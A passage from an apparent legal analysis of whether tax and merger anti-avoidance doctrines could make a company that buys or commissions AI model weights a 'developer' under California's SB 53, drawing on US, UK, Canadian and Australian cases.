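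Companies can also arrange their contracts to suit a test like this. One federal tax credit is available only to the "producer" of the goods. *Contract manufacturing*, from projectfinance.law, advises customers who want to count as the producer, instead of the factory, to direct the design, manage the costs and pay the factory its costs plus a fixed fee. Buyer's lawyers could do the reverse by agreeing to a fixed price and putting the chips in Maker's name. Buyer would lose some control over the training, and Maker would probably charge more for taking the risk.

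The cases are less helpful when two companies each do part of the training. In *Record Guild of America v. United States* (1959), a company did the first five of eight steps in making illustrated records, and a factory did the other three. The Court of Claims thought that Congress meant the tax to apply to the cost of the whole process. By analogy, a court could add Maker's 0.8 × 10^26 operations to Buyer's 0.3 × 10^26 and treat the finished model as a frontier model. The court would still have to decide which company had trained the model.

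### A finished model is a finished article

A weights purchase is an easier case, and it favours Buyer. Maker chose the design, paid for the computing, bore the risk and could have sold to anyone. The same facts made the rubber companies the manufacturers in *Air Lift*. If Maker keeps a licence to use and sell the model, the deal also resembles the one in the IRS's ruling on the car part, where even buying the patents did not make the buyer the manufacturer.

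The excise cases also decided only which company owed the tax, since one of them owed it in any event. If Peckat had won, the stamping company would have been the manufacturer, and the government would have lost about eight cents a visor. The tax had no exemption for small factories. Under SB 53, a ruling that Maker is the developer means that nobody owes the heavier duties, because Maker's revenue is too low. A judge might therefore feel more pressure to find a way to apply those duties to Buyer. However, the legislature chose the revenue threshold, and a court can hardly say that a result defeats the statute's purpose when the threshold is designed to produce it.

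Canada's sales tax law covered own-brand sellers by defining "manufacturer" to include anyone who held a patent, sales or other right in goods that someone else was making for them. In *Her Majesty the Queen v. Rexair of Canada Limited* (1956), the Exchequer Court of Canada held that a company owed the tax on electrical appliances made to its specifications. In *Turnbull Elevator Co. of Canada Ltd. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1962), the court refused to refund the tax to a company that sold footwear under its own trade mark. The company had picked most of the styles from lines that the factory already made for itself or for other customers, which is close to choosing a model from a catalogue.

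### The statutory test of economic substance

In 2010, Congress added a general test for tax-driven transactions to the US tax code, in section 7701(o). A transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Some courts had previously accepted transactions that met only one of these requirements. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit must show that its present value is substantial compared with the present value of the expected tax saving.

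A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Good faith is no defence, even if a lawyer approved the deal.

An ordinary weights purchase would meet both requirements of a similar test in an AI statute. If Buyer pays $300 million for Maker's model, its economic position changes because it gets a product it can sell, and the purchase has an obvious purpose apart from avoiding paperwork. The shell lab would probably fail the test, because Buyer would end up with the same model whether or not the shell existed.

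Section 7701(o) covers only income tax benefits, so it could not itself apply to an AI duty, or even to the excise tax on manufacturers. Congress also let the courts decide when the doctrine is relevant. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), which concerned a couple's deductions for payments to small insurance companies they owned, the US Tax Court held that a judge must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying its two requirements. The court found it relevant and ruled against the couple.

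### Deals that courts have left alone

In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), Worthen, an Arkansas bank, wanted a new headquarters, but banking regulators would not let it finance and own the building in the usual way. Frank Lyon, a furniture distributor, bought the building from Worthen and leased it back. Lyon put in $500,000 of its own money and borrowed about $7.1 million, and Worthen's rent initially matched the loan payments. Worthen could buy the building back for the remaining debt plus Lyon's $500,000 with interest. The government argued that the bank was the real owner and that Lyon had only lent it money.

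The Supreme Court held that Lyon was the owner and could claim the tax deductions. Lyon was personally liable for the loan, and the arrangement involved several independent parties. The Court also gave weight to the "business or regulatory realities" that had encouraged the deal. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI law. A deal shaped by regulation has a purpose other than tax, but in a case about an AI safety statute, the regulation that shaped the deal might be the one that the regulator accuses Buyer of avoiding.

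*Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017) is the stronger precedent for Buyer. Congress had created a type of export company that pays no corporate income tax and a retirement account, the Roth IRA, whose investment gains are normally tax-free. One family combined the two. Its manufacturing company paid commissions to an export company, which passed the money to two sons' Roth IRAs. Each account had invested $1,500 in 2001 and held more than $3 million by 2008. The IRS treated the payments as dividends to the family, followed by contributions to the accounts far above the legal limit.

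The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Tax Court's decision for the government. Congress had designed these export companies to shift income without doing any real business, so the court could not object that this one did none. Judge Jeffrey Sutton accepted that courts may correct a label that misdescribes a transaction, but not that the IRS could replace one accurately described transaction with another because the second produced more tax. Two other federal appeals courts also ruled for members of the family in 2018.

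If Maker trained a model by itself and then sold the weights to Buyer, their contract is accurate in calling the deal a sale, and a court could make Buyer the developer only by replacing a true description with a false one. By contrast, Gregory called something a reorganisation that wasn't one, and the English landlords called a powerless shell the owner.

### Can a court read "trained" the same way?

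"Owner" and "manufacturer" are easier to interpret broadly than "trained." One person can legally own a building while another controls it, so a judge has to decide which of them the legislature meant. "Manufacturer" can mean either the company that runs the machines or the one that directs the work and sells the product. "Trained" can also be ambiguous when one company directs another's staff, and a court could reasonably apply *Carbon Steel* there. But "trained" refers to a past event, so if Buyer first heard of the model after training had ended, Buyer did not train it in any sense of the word.

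Courts read statutes more cautiously when penalties are at stake. In *Commissioner v. Acker* (1959), a taxpayer had failed to file an estimate of his tax. A Treasury regulation treated the missing estimate as an estimate of zero, which added a second penalty for underestimating. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the regulation, holding that nobody should pay a penalty unless "the words of the statute plainly impose it". SB 53 also carries penalties, and a company that has trained no model would have a good argument that it had no warning that the Act applied to it.

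This argument has limits. In *Carbon Steel*, the Supreme Court acknowledged the rule of strict construction but would not let it make the statute ineffective. California courts can also give a broad reading, in regulators' favor, to laws that protect the public. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), manufacturers of taps that leached lead argued that tap water was not a "source of drinking water" under a state law on toxic chemicals. The California Supreme Court read the phrase broadly and ruled against them, even though the law carried heavy civil penalties.

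If Buyer commissioned the training, directed the run, paid for the computing and took the whole output, California's attorney general has a realistic chance of having Buyer held to be the developer. The chance is much smaller if a fixed-price contract left decisions about the run to Maker. If Buyer only purchased the weights, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to ignore the training requirement altogether, and explain why the legislature defined a developer by training if it also meant to include buyers. The removal of the transfer clause makes this argument even harder in New York.

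## Linked steps treated as one deal: the step-transaction doctrine and Microsoft's Inflection deal

Buyer could split the commissioning of a model into several contracts. It could lend Maker the money for a training run, let Maker train the model on its own account, and buy the weights when they are ready. Each contract would be genuine, and none of them alone would make Buyer look like a developer. American tax courts often face this kind of problem, and they use the step-transaction doctrine to treat formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong together. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of the typical taxpayer in such cases, who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax. A court may then ignore the stops or rearrange them.

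### Buying a company to get its mill

Kimbell-Diamond, a Texas milling company, lost a mill to a fire in 1942. To replace it, the company bought all the shares of Whaley Mill & Elevator, which owned another mill, and dissolved Whaley within days. The tax code let a parent company that dissolved a subsidiary take over the subsidiary's tax figures for its assets. Whaley's figures were higher than the price Kimbell-Diamond had paid, so Kimbell-Diamond claimed larger depreciation deductions. In *Kimbell-Diamond Milling Co. v. Commissioner* (1950), the Tax Court held that the share purchase and the dissolution were a single transaction, the purchase of a mill, because the company's only aim was to get the mill. It therefore had to base its deductions on the price it had paid.

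This reasoning could help Buyer if courts applied it to AI law. If Buyer acquires Maker's shares, Maker owes the full duties under SB 53, because Buyer's revenue now counts. If Buyer then moves the weights to another subsidiary and dissolves Maker, a court following *Kimbell-Diamond* would treat the sequence as a weights purchase, and nobody would owe the full duties. A regulator would want the court to keep the steps separate. Congress later replaced the *Kimbell-Diamond* rule with an election in section 338 of the tax code, which lets a company that buys another choose whether to be taxed as if it had bought the assets.

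Court Holding Company, owned by a married couple, orally agreed to sell its apartment building. After its lawyer warned that it would owe a large tax on the sale, the company transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the same purchaser days later on much the same terms. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the company owed the tax because it had made the sale. The Court looked at every step from the start of the negotiations, and would not treat the sale as the couple's just because title had passed through them.

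Cumberland Public Service, a Kentucky power company, faced competition from a cooperative that sold cheap federal electricity. Its shareholders offered the cooperative their shares, but the cooperative wanted to buy only the company's power lines and equipment. The company turned that offer down because of the tax it would owe. The shareholders then proposed to take the equipment out of the company and sell it themselves, and the cooperative accepted. In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the company owed no tax on the sale, although the shareholders had chosen this route largely to save tax. The company had never agreed to sell, and the lower court had found that the shareholders were the real sellers.

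Suppose Buyer designs a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and reserves the chips, then passes the project to Maker when Buyer's lawyers mention SB 53. Maker carries out the plan and delivers the weights. This is close to *Court Holding*, and a court could reasonably see Maker as a conduit for Buyer's own training run. If Buyer instead decides at the outset not to train and looks for a lab that is building its own model, the case is closer to *Cumberland*, even if Buyer did so to avoid the duties.

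### The three tests

Courts have used three tests to decide whether steps belong together. The strictest, the binding-commitment test, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). In 1961, Pacific Telephone moved its business in three states into a new company, Northwest. That autumn it gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57% of Northwest's shares at $16, roughly $10 below the market price. It said it expected to offer the rest within about three years, and did so in 1963. The shareholders would have owed no tax on the discount if Pacific had handed over control of Northwest, defined in the tax code as 80% of the shares, so they needed the two offers to count as one.

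The Court refused to combine the two offers. The first could count as a step towards handing over control only if Pacific had a binding commitment to make the second, and Pacific had only said that it expected to do so. The Court did not want the tax on a distribution made in 1961 to depend on what the company might decide years later.

The end-result test depends on what the parties intended from the start. In *King Enterprises, Inc. v. the United States* (1969), decided by the U.S. Court of Claims, the juice company Minute Maid had bought all the shares of Tenco for cash, promissory notes and its own stock, then merged Tenco into itself the following year. King Enterprises, one of the sellers, argued that the sale and the merger formed one reorganisation, which would reduce its tax on the cash. King Enterprises won, although Minute Maid had no binding commitment to merge when it bought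 the shares. According to the headnotes reprinted by the publisher Tax Notes, no test is universal, but the end-result and interdependence tests are the basic ones.

Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether one step would have been "fruitless" without the others, as the law firm Wood LLP puts it. In *Associated Wholesale Grocers v. United States* (1991), for example, a grocery group sold a subsidiary, Weston, to a purchaser that sold most of Weston's assets straight back under a linked agreement. The group claimed a loss of about $2.35 million on the sale. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, combined the two agreements and held that the group had really wound up its own subsidiary, on which the tax code allows no loss.

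In *King* and *Gordon*, the taxpayers wanted the steps combined. A regulator who persuades a court to bring the doctrine into AI law should therefore expect companies to use it too, as Buyer would in the *Kimbell-Diamond* example. The doctrine has already reached beyond federal income tax. In *Read v. Supervisor of Assessments* (1999), the Supreme Court of Maryland considered it in a dispute over a state tax on land that its owner had withdrawn from a forest conservation agreement and then sold. The court upheld the tax.

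### A loan, an option and a finished model

Suppose Buyer lends Maker $300 million for computing and takes an option to buy the weights for $350 million, with the loan counting towards the price. Maker trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Buyer exercises the option nine months after making the loan. Even with the sale, Maker's revenue for the year is $390 million, which is below California's $500 million limit.

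If a court combines these steps, Buyer has commissioned the model by paying for a training run and receiving the result. In Europe, that would make Buyer the provider once it put the model on the market, because the EU AI Act covers a company that has a model developed for it. In California, the regulator would still face the unsettled question of whether SB 53 covers commissioned training.

Under the binding-commitment test the steps stay separate, because an option leaves Buyer free not to buy. That would change if Maker also had the right to make Buyer take the weights at the same price. Buyer would force the sale if the model turned out to be worth more than $350 million, and Maker would force it if the model was worth less. One of them would almost always want the sale, so it would be nearly certain from the day they signed.

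The end-result test depends on evidence of Buyer's plans. If Buyer's board approved a product launch built on Maker's future model, a court would probably combine the steps. Buyer could answer that it took an option because it had not decided. A board paper comparing Maker's model with other candidates would support that.

Under the interdependence test, the terms of the loan matter most. Maker would need more than seven years of its entire revenue to repay $300 million, so if it had no other source of money, Buyer had little reason to lend except to get the model. A loan at a market rate, secured on chips that Maker owns, would make sense even if Buyer never exercised the option. The test also depends on whether the parties could have completed each step without the others. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a conservation body held options on three parcels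 of land at bargain prices. The IRS argued that the three transfers depended on one another, in which case the sellers would have lost their charitable deductions. The court disagreed because the conservation body could have exercised any option without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

| Facts | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan and option, exercised after nine months | Separate | One deal, if Buyer planned to take the model | One deal, if Maker could not otherwise repay |
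| The same, but Buyer must buy if the model passes agreed tests | One deal | One deal | One deal |
| Loan but no option | Separate | Separate, unless other evidence shows a plan | Separate, if Maker could sell to others |
| Loan and option, and a rival bids $600 million | Separate | Still one deal, if Buyer planned it | Probably separate |
| Loan and option, exercised two years after training | Separate | Probably separate | Probably separate |

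If Buyer has an option, a rival's bid doesn't change the result under the end-result test, because Maker cannot accept the bid unless Buyer declines. The bid does weaken the case that the steps are interdependent. If Buyer had declined, Maker could have sold to the rival and repaid the loan with interest, so the loan was worth making without the purchase. If Buyer has no option and must outbid the rival, the purchase looks like an ordinary sale that Buyer might have lost, and the steps are probably separate under all three tests.

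A two-year gap makes Buyer's intentions harder to prove. Wood LLP notes that the IRS and the courts have long treated the time between steps as relevant. AI models also lose value quickly, so few companies would lend money today to own a two-year-old model later. If Maker spent those two years selling access to the model and paying down the loan, the loan had an independent purpose. A binding commitment made at the start would still connect the steps, because the test depends on what the parties owed each other when they signed. Pacific's two offers were about 21 months apart, but they were separate because no binding commitment linked them.

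Buyer's lawyers would plan around these tests by choosing an option over an obligation to buy, charging market interest and keeping the launch plan out of the board papers until the model was finished. But the financing would then cost Maker more, and Buyer would run a real risk of losing the model to someone else or finding that nobody wanted it. The Tax Adviser notes that courts have seldom applied the binding-commitment test, so having no obligation to buy may not protect Buyer if everything else points to a single plan.

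### Courts combine steps but do not invent them

In 1980, the oil company Mobil wanted to buy Vickers, the energy business of the conglomerate Esmark. Mobil bought just over half of Esmark's shares from the public and traded them to Esmark for Vickers, which let Esmark avoid a large tax on the sale. The IRS argued that, in substance, Esmark had sold Vickers for cash and used the money to buy back its own shares. In *Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1988), the Tax Court rejected this argument because Mobil had actually bought the shares, and the IRS's version replaced the real steps with invented ones instead of merging them. The Court of Claims had said in *Sheppard v. United States* (1966) that the step-transaction doctrine "cannot generate events which never took place".

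That limit protects an ordinary purchase of model weights. If Maker finished its model in March and Buyer first called in May, the only steps are Maker's training and sale of the model, and combining them still leaves Maker as the developer. To treat Buyer as the developer, a court would have to invent an order or payment that came before the training.

Contact during training is harder to assess. If Buyer called when Maker was halfway through its run and paid for the remaining 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a court could combine that payment with the later sale. But the first half of the run would still be Maker's own, and the court would have to decide whether paying for the second half makes Buyer a developer. Buyer's share alone exceeds the US threshold, so if SB 53 covers commissioned training, a regulator would have a reasonable case.

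### Microsoft hires most of Inflection

Inflection AI, a start-up with about 70 employees, had trained its own language models and used them to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and licensed its models without buying the company. According to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024), Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors, some of whom received 1.5 times what they had put in. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, the $650 million consisted of $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring.

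The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry in July 2024. It could review the deal only if two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct. Microsoft argued that it had acquired no enterprise because employees had resigned one by one, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone. Microsoft said the licence was meant to let its new staff use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

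The CMA disagreed on September 4, 2024. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), treats the job offers, the licence, the waiver, an enlarged line of credit and promised technical support as one transaction. UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so the CMA asked whether Inflection's work had continued inside Microsoft. It found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring the same number of engineers on the open market, because the team already shared projects and ways of working. It thought the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence.

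The CMA's reasoning about the separate job offers resembles the interdependence test. Microsoft needed the waiver before it could make the offers, and it made them to all of Inflection's employees. Each person signed an individual contract, but this did not change the "economic reality" that the core of the team had moved. The CMA did not need to find that Microsoft had intended to avoid merger review.

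The CMA then cleared the deal. Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the ordinary test for reviewing a merger, so the CMA relied on an alternative that requires a combined share of at least 25% in some category of goods or services. It counted visits to chatbot websites and included OpenAI's ChatGPT on Microsoft's side, which gave a combined share of 60% to 70%. Inflection accounted for no more than five percentage points of that. The CMA found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had never put much pressure on its larger rivals and that Inflection would have struggled to win users from them.

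The authority does not treat every AI partnership as a merger. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* recounts that the authority had decided in May 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's agreements with the French lab Mistral. Microsoft was to hold less than 1% of Mistral, and the other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the British concept of an enterprise, because its duties attach to the person who trained the model. If Buyer made a similar deal with Maker, Maker would remain a small frontier developer with hardly anyone left to notice an incident. Buyer would run a copy of the model with the help of the people who trained it, but would have no duties under the act. If the team then trained a new model at Buyer using more than 10^26 operations, Buyer would become a large frontier developer. That would close the gap for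 later models, but it could stay open indefinitely for the licensed one.

### The American rule against avoidance devices

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing acquisitions above a certain size, so the agencies can examine a merger before the companies combine. Rule 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device whose purpose is to avoid the Act and apply the Act to the substance of what happened.

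HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm article, reviews the few cases the government has brought. In the 1980s, some investors wanted to build up stakes in companies without alerting them. An investment bank bought part of the shares, and the investor and the bank each had the right to force a transfer to the investor later. The law did not add the two holdings together, so neither filed. The government argued that the bank was the investor's agent. The investors settled, including Donald Trump, who paid $750,000. These paired rights work like the ones that would make Buyer's purchase of the weights nearly certain.

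A later case is even closer to the loan and option. In March 2016, Toshiba needed to record the sale of its medical equipment business before its financial year ended, which left no time for merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over nearly all the voting shares, while a specially formed company held the few existing voting shares. Canon then filed its notification and exercised the options in December. The agencies alleged that Canon had owned the business in substance since March, because it stood to gain or lose from any change in value and the special company did not. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million. The FTC later stressed that a device counts as avoidance whether it eliminates the filing or only delays it.

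It would also be useful to ask who carries the risk under Buyer's loan. If Maker must repay the $300 million even when the training fails, Maker took the risk of building a bad model. If the contract cancels the debt when the training fails, Buyer took that risk and looks much more like a customer who commissioned the training run.

FTC staff identify an avoidance device by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. A legitimate purpose is no defence. Toshiba did need cash, but it got the money in March only because Canon did not wait for clearance. HSF Kramer considers the inquiry more complex and adds other signs, such as payment in full before filing or ownership that shifts once the agencies have approved the deal. It also points out that a price just under the reporting threshold is lawful even if the parties chose it to avoid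 a filing, because the purchaser has actually bought less. By the same reasoning, a company could stop a training run at 0.99 × 10^26 operations and have no duties under the US laws.

The staff's question would separate two purchases by Buyer that look identical on paper. Buyer might pick Maker's model because it writes the best code, which is a benefit unrelated to safety law, or because writing a framework and risk assessments would delay its launch by three months, in which case the benefit comes from escaping the duty. But even in the second case, the rule only requires the regulator to apply the statute to the substance of the deal. If the substance is the purchase of a finished model, and the statute covers only training, Buyer still has no duty under it.

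### Nvidia and Groq

Licence-and-hire deals pose the same problem for the agencies. The FTC office that administers the filing rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, however high the price, and that hiring people is not an acquisition. Google used the structure in 2025 with Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. In December 2025, Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running finished models. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, and a news agency report from September 2026 puts it at $17 billion. Groq still exists, runs a cloud service and is free to license the same technology to others.

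Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to both agencies in February to complain that such deals let large technology companies skip the usual review. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already raised the issue in January (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division later called the deals a "red flag", according to the law firm Torys (2026). Merger enforcement has otherwise been fairly relaxed, and Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more permissive climate for technology deals in the first half of the year.

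A Justice Department investigation may become the first known test of the rule against this kind of deal. The department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relays the New York Times. It began soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. No public complaint has followed so far.

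HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not reach such deals. It says that nobody acted as a hidden agent, that ownership did not shift later, and that treating the licence and the hiring as one step would still leave nothing that the Act requires companies to report. The firm makes an exception for a licence that is non-exclusive only in name, for instance because the licensor dissolves after granting it. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, The Next Web also expects the case to be difficult, since antitrust law generally focuses on changes of control and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control.

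Senators Warren and Blumenthal made their best argument, a practical one, in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia's chief executive. They wrote that Groq's technology would lose much of its value to other licensees once the engineers who could improve it had left. The CMA also relied on the importance of an AI company's staff when it treated Inflection's team as the core of the business. But the CMA was applying a statute that looks at where a business's activities have gone, and Rule 801.90 can only lead the American agencies back to an Act that covers acquisitions of shares and assets.

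The New York Times reported that the Justice Department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to unwind the deal. Merger review is meant to examine deals before they close, so a penalty years later does little to serve that purpose. A late ruling would be more useful under an AI safety law, because Buyer would probably still be running the model and could be ordered to assess its risks from then on.

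## General anti-avoidance rules: Canada's Deans Knight and Australia's PepsiCo

A court that considers the substance of a deal must still apply the statute as written. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) can go further by letting a tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the tax code, correctly interpreted, but defeats the purpose of the provision the taxpayer used or avoided.

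Canada enacted its GAAR in 1988. Parliament had been answering each avoidance scheme with a specific rule, and tax advisers kept finding ways around the new rules. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue fell $1.2 billion short of initial forecasts, which officials blamed mostly on companies' unexpected use of past losses. (Sums in the Canadian cases are in Canadian dollars.)

### Three questions and a fleet of trailers

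In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the rule applies when there is a tax benefit, an avoidance transaction, and abuse. At that time, an avoidance transaction was one not arranged primarily for a genuine purpose other than the tax benefit. A transaction is abusive if its result defeats the purpose of the provisions involved. The taxpayer has to disprove the first two requirements. The government has to prove the third, and the taxpayer wins if the abuse is unclear.

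Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, borrowed about $100 million of the $120 million it paid a leasing company for trailers. It leased them to an intermediary, which sublet them to the seller. The seller paid all its rent in advance, and a deposit and a bond covered most of what Canada Trustco could lose. Canada Trustco claimed $31.2 million of depreciation on the trailers against $51.8 million of other leasing income.

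The government argued that the deduction was meant for owners with money at risk. The Court unanimously rejected this because the Act allowed a deduction for "cost", which had the settled meaning of the amount paid, and Parliament had mentioned economic risk expressly where it wanted risk to count. Buyer could make the same argument about "trained", since a legislature that wanted to cover companies that acquire a model could have said so, as New York's legislature briefly did.

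### Control without a majority

*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) had the opposite outcome. In 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company in British Columbia, had six months of cash left and about $90 million of unused losses, research expenses and tax credits. A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits for up to 20 years. It loses that right if someone acquires control of it, unless it carries on the same or a similar business. Control generally means holding enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

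Forbes's finance chief told the board that the company could turn the unused deductions into cash at 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. Forbes then moved its assets and debts into a new parent company, Newco, and kept little except the deductions. Matco, a venture capital firm, paid about $3 million for a loan note convertible into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares, together 79% of the equity. Matco also guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 for the remaining shares, which carried 65% of the votes. Newco did not have to sell them, so Matco had no right to a majority of the votes.

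The contract gave Matco most of the powers of a majority owner anyway. Without Matco's consent, Forbes could not issue shares, pay dividends, borrow, sign contracts or do anything except pursue the business opportunity that Matco would find for it. If Newco refused the opportunity, it lost the guarantee. If anyone acquired legal control, Newco had to buy back the note and pay Matco another $1 million. An agreement signed by every shareholder can create legal control, so Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a company that was not a party to the contract.

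Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy high-yield debt. Forbes was renamed Deans Knight Income Corporation and used to raise just over $100 million from the public in March 2009. Over four years, the company deducted nearly $65 million from its profits. The government disallowed the deductions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to one. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced that it would forfeit about $21.6 million, which it had paid in 2014 to limit interest and penalties.

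Both sides accepted that nobody had acquired legal control. Justice Malcolm Rowe, for the majority, separated the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to achieve it. The legal control test was only the means, and it was clear and suited ordinary deals. The reason was to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses against the profits of a different business. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control, and the company had kept nothing from its former business except its deductions.

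Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, thought that Parliament had meant exactly what it enacted, because it used a broader test, control in fact, elsewhere in the same Act but not here. She objected that functional equivalence "has no known boundaries", when investors in struggling companies need to know in advance whether the losses will remain deductible. She relied on *Alta Energy* (2021), in which the Court let a Luxembourg company use a treaty exemption without showing substantial economic ties to Luxembourg, because Canada had knowingly left the exemption open.

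Rowe answered the point about certainty by noting that the rule affects few deals, mostly between well-advised parties. The company's prospectus had warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the deductions. Côté replied that such warnings are routine.

*Deans Knight* would be most useful to a regulator dealing with an exclusive licence. Suppose Buyer owns 35% of Maker, has the sole right to sell its models, and can veto every contract and training run. A court following Rowe could treat this as equivalent to control and add Buyer's revenue to Maker's. SB 53 doesn't define "control", however, so a court might be able to do this even without a GAAR.

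Deans Knight is harder to apply to a weights purchase. The regulator would have to argue that the law regulates training only as a means of making large companies assess the frontier models they profit from. Buyer would answer, as Côté did, that a legislature that sees a gap and leaves it open has made a choice. The dropped transfer clause makes this answer stronger in New York than in California.

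### The 2024 changes and the evidence that GAARs work

The government began consulting on a stronger rule in 2022, before the Supreme Court decided *Deans Knight*, and Parliament amended the existing rule in June 2024. According to EY (2024), most of the changes apply to transactions after 2023, and the penalty applies from June 20, 2024.

The first change lowers the purpose threshold. Before the amendment, a transaction was safe at the second step under the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* if the taxpayer had arranged it "primarily for bona fide purposes other than to obtain the tax benefit". Now it is an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. Suppose Buyer chose Maker's model both for its code and to avoid the delay of writing a safety framework. Under an AI version of the old test, Buyer could argue that the code was its primary reason. That argument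 would not help under the new test.

Under the second change, the Government of Canada's current text treats a significant lack of economic substance as "an important consideration that tends to indicate" abuse. Signs of such a lack include a deal that leaves the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss essentially unchanged, or an expected tax saving larger than the expected non-tax return. A deal like Canada Trustco's, with so little at risk, would now be harder to defend. An ordinary purchase of model weights would pass, as it would under the American test.

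The third change adds a penalty of 25% of the extra tax. If the whole $21.6 million in *Deans Knight* was tax, a similar company would now owe about $5.4 million more. A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction under the Act's reporting rules, or by showing that it reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical deal. In *Lipson v. Minister of National Revenue* (2009), the Supreme Court had called the GAAR "neither a penal provision nor a hammer". Before this change, a company that lost its case paid roughly what it would have owed anyway, with interest, so it had little reason not to try.

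It is much less clear how far a GAAR changes what companies do. Canada's finance department called the rule "reasonably effective" in its 2022 consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. The tax scholar Krishna, in *GAAR and The Westminster Principle*, calls the tax agency's success with it mixed and attributes the 2024 changes to the government's frustration. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the department had not explained which cases it should have won, or whether it had lost them because of the rule or how it argued them.

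These opinions and court results don't measure companies' behaviour. Even a full count of wins and losses would miss the schemes that advisers talked their clients out of. A good study would compare companies that came under a new GAAR with similar companies that did not, before and after the change. That is difficult because governments often introduce a GAAR alongside other tax reforms, as Canada did. *Deans Knight* is a discouraging example because the company warned its investors about the GAAR risk and still raised the money. A legislator shouldn't assume that a similar rule for AI would deter many deals.

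### PepsiCo and the missing counterfactual

Australia's *PepsiCo* case also began with a company buying something finished. Schweppes Australia bottled and sold drinks for PepsiCo and its subsidiary Stokely-Van Camp, which owns Gatorade. Schweppes bought the flavour concentrate from an Australian PepsiCo company. The agreements let Schweppes use the brands and other intellectual property it needed without requiring a royalty, which is a payment for using someone else's rights. Australia taxes royalties paid abroad.

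The tax office argued that part of the price of the concentrate was really a royalty. If that failed, it claimed diverted profits tax, which is part of Australia's general anti-avoidance law and uses the same idea of a tax benefit. Leslie's *Landmark PepsiCo decision on Australian royalty withholding and diverted profits tax* puts the sums at about A$3.6 million for the royalty claim and A$28.9 million for the diverted profits tax claim. Nobody alleged that the agreements were a sham.

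The tax office won at trial, lost on appeal by two judges to one, and lost again in the High Court in *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025). All seven High Court judges agreed that PepsiCo owed no royalty tax, because Schweppes had paid the Australian company rather than the American owners of the brands. They split four to three in PepsiCo's favour on the diverted profits tax.

To find a tax benefit under the Australian rule, a court compares what happened with what would have happened, or might reasonably be expected to have happened, without the scheme. This comparison case, called an "alternative postulate", must be a reasonable alternative to the scheme. The tax office proposed, as alternatives, agreements in which part of Schweppes's payment would have been a royalty. The majority held that Schweppes had paid only for concentrate. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *High Court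 delivers sweet victory to brand owners in PepsiCo royalty fight*, the majority found no reasonable alternative to the deal, so there was no tax benefit to cancel.

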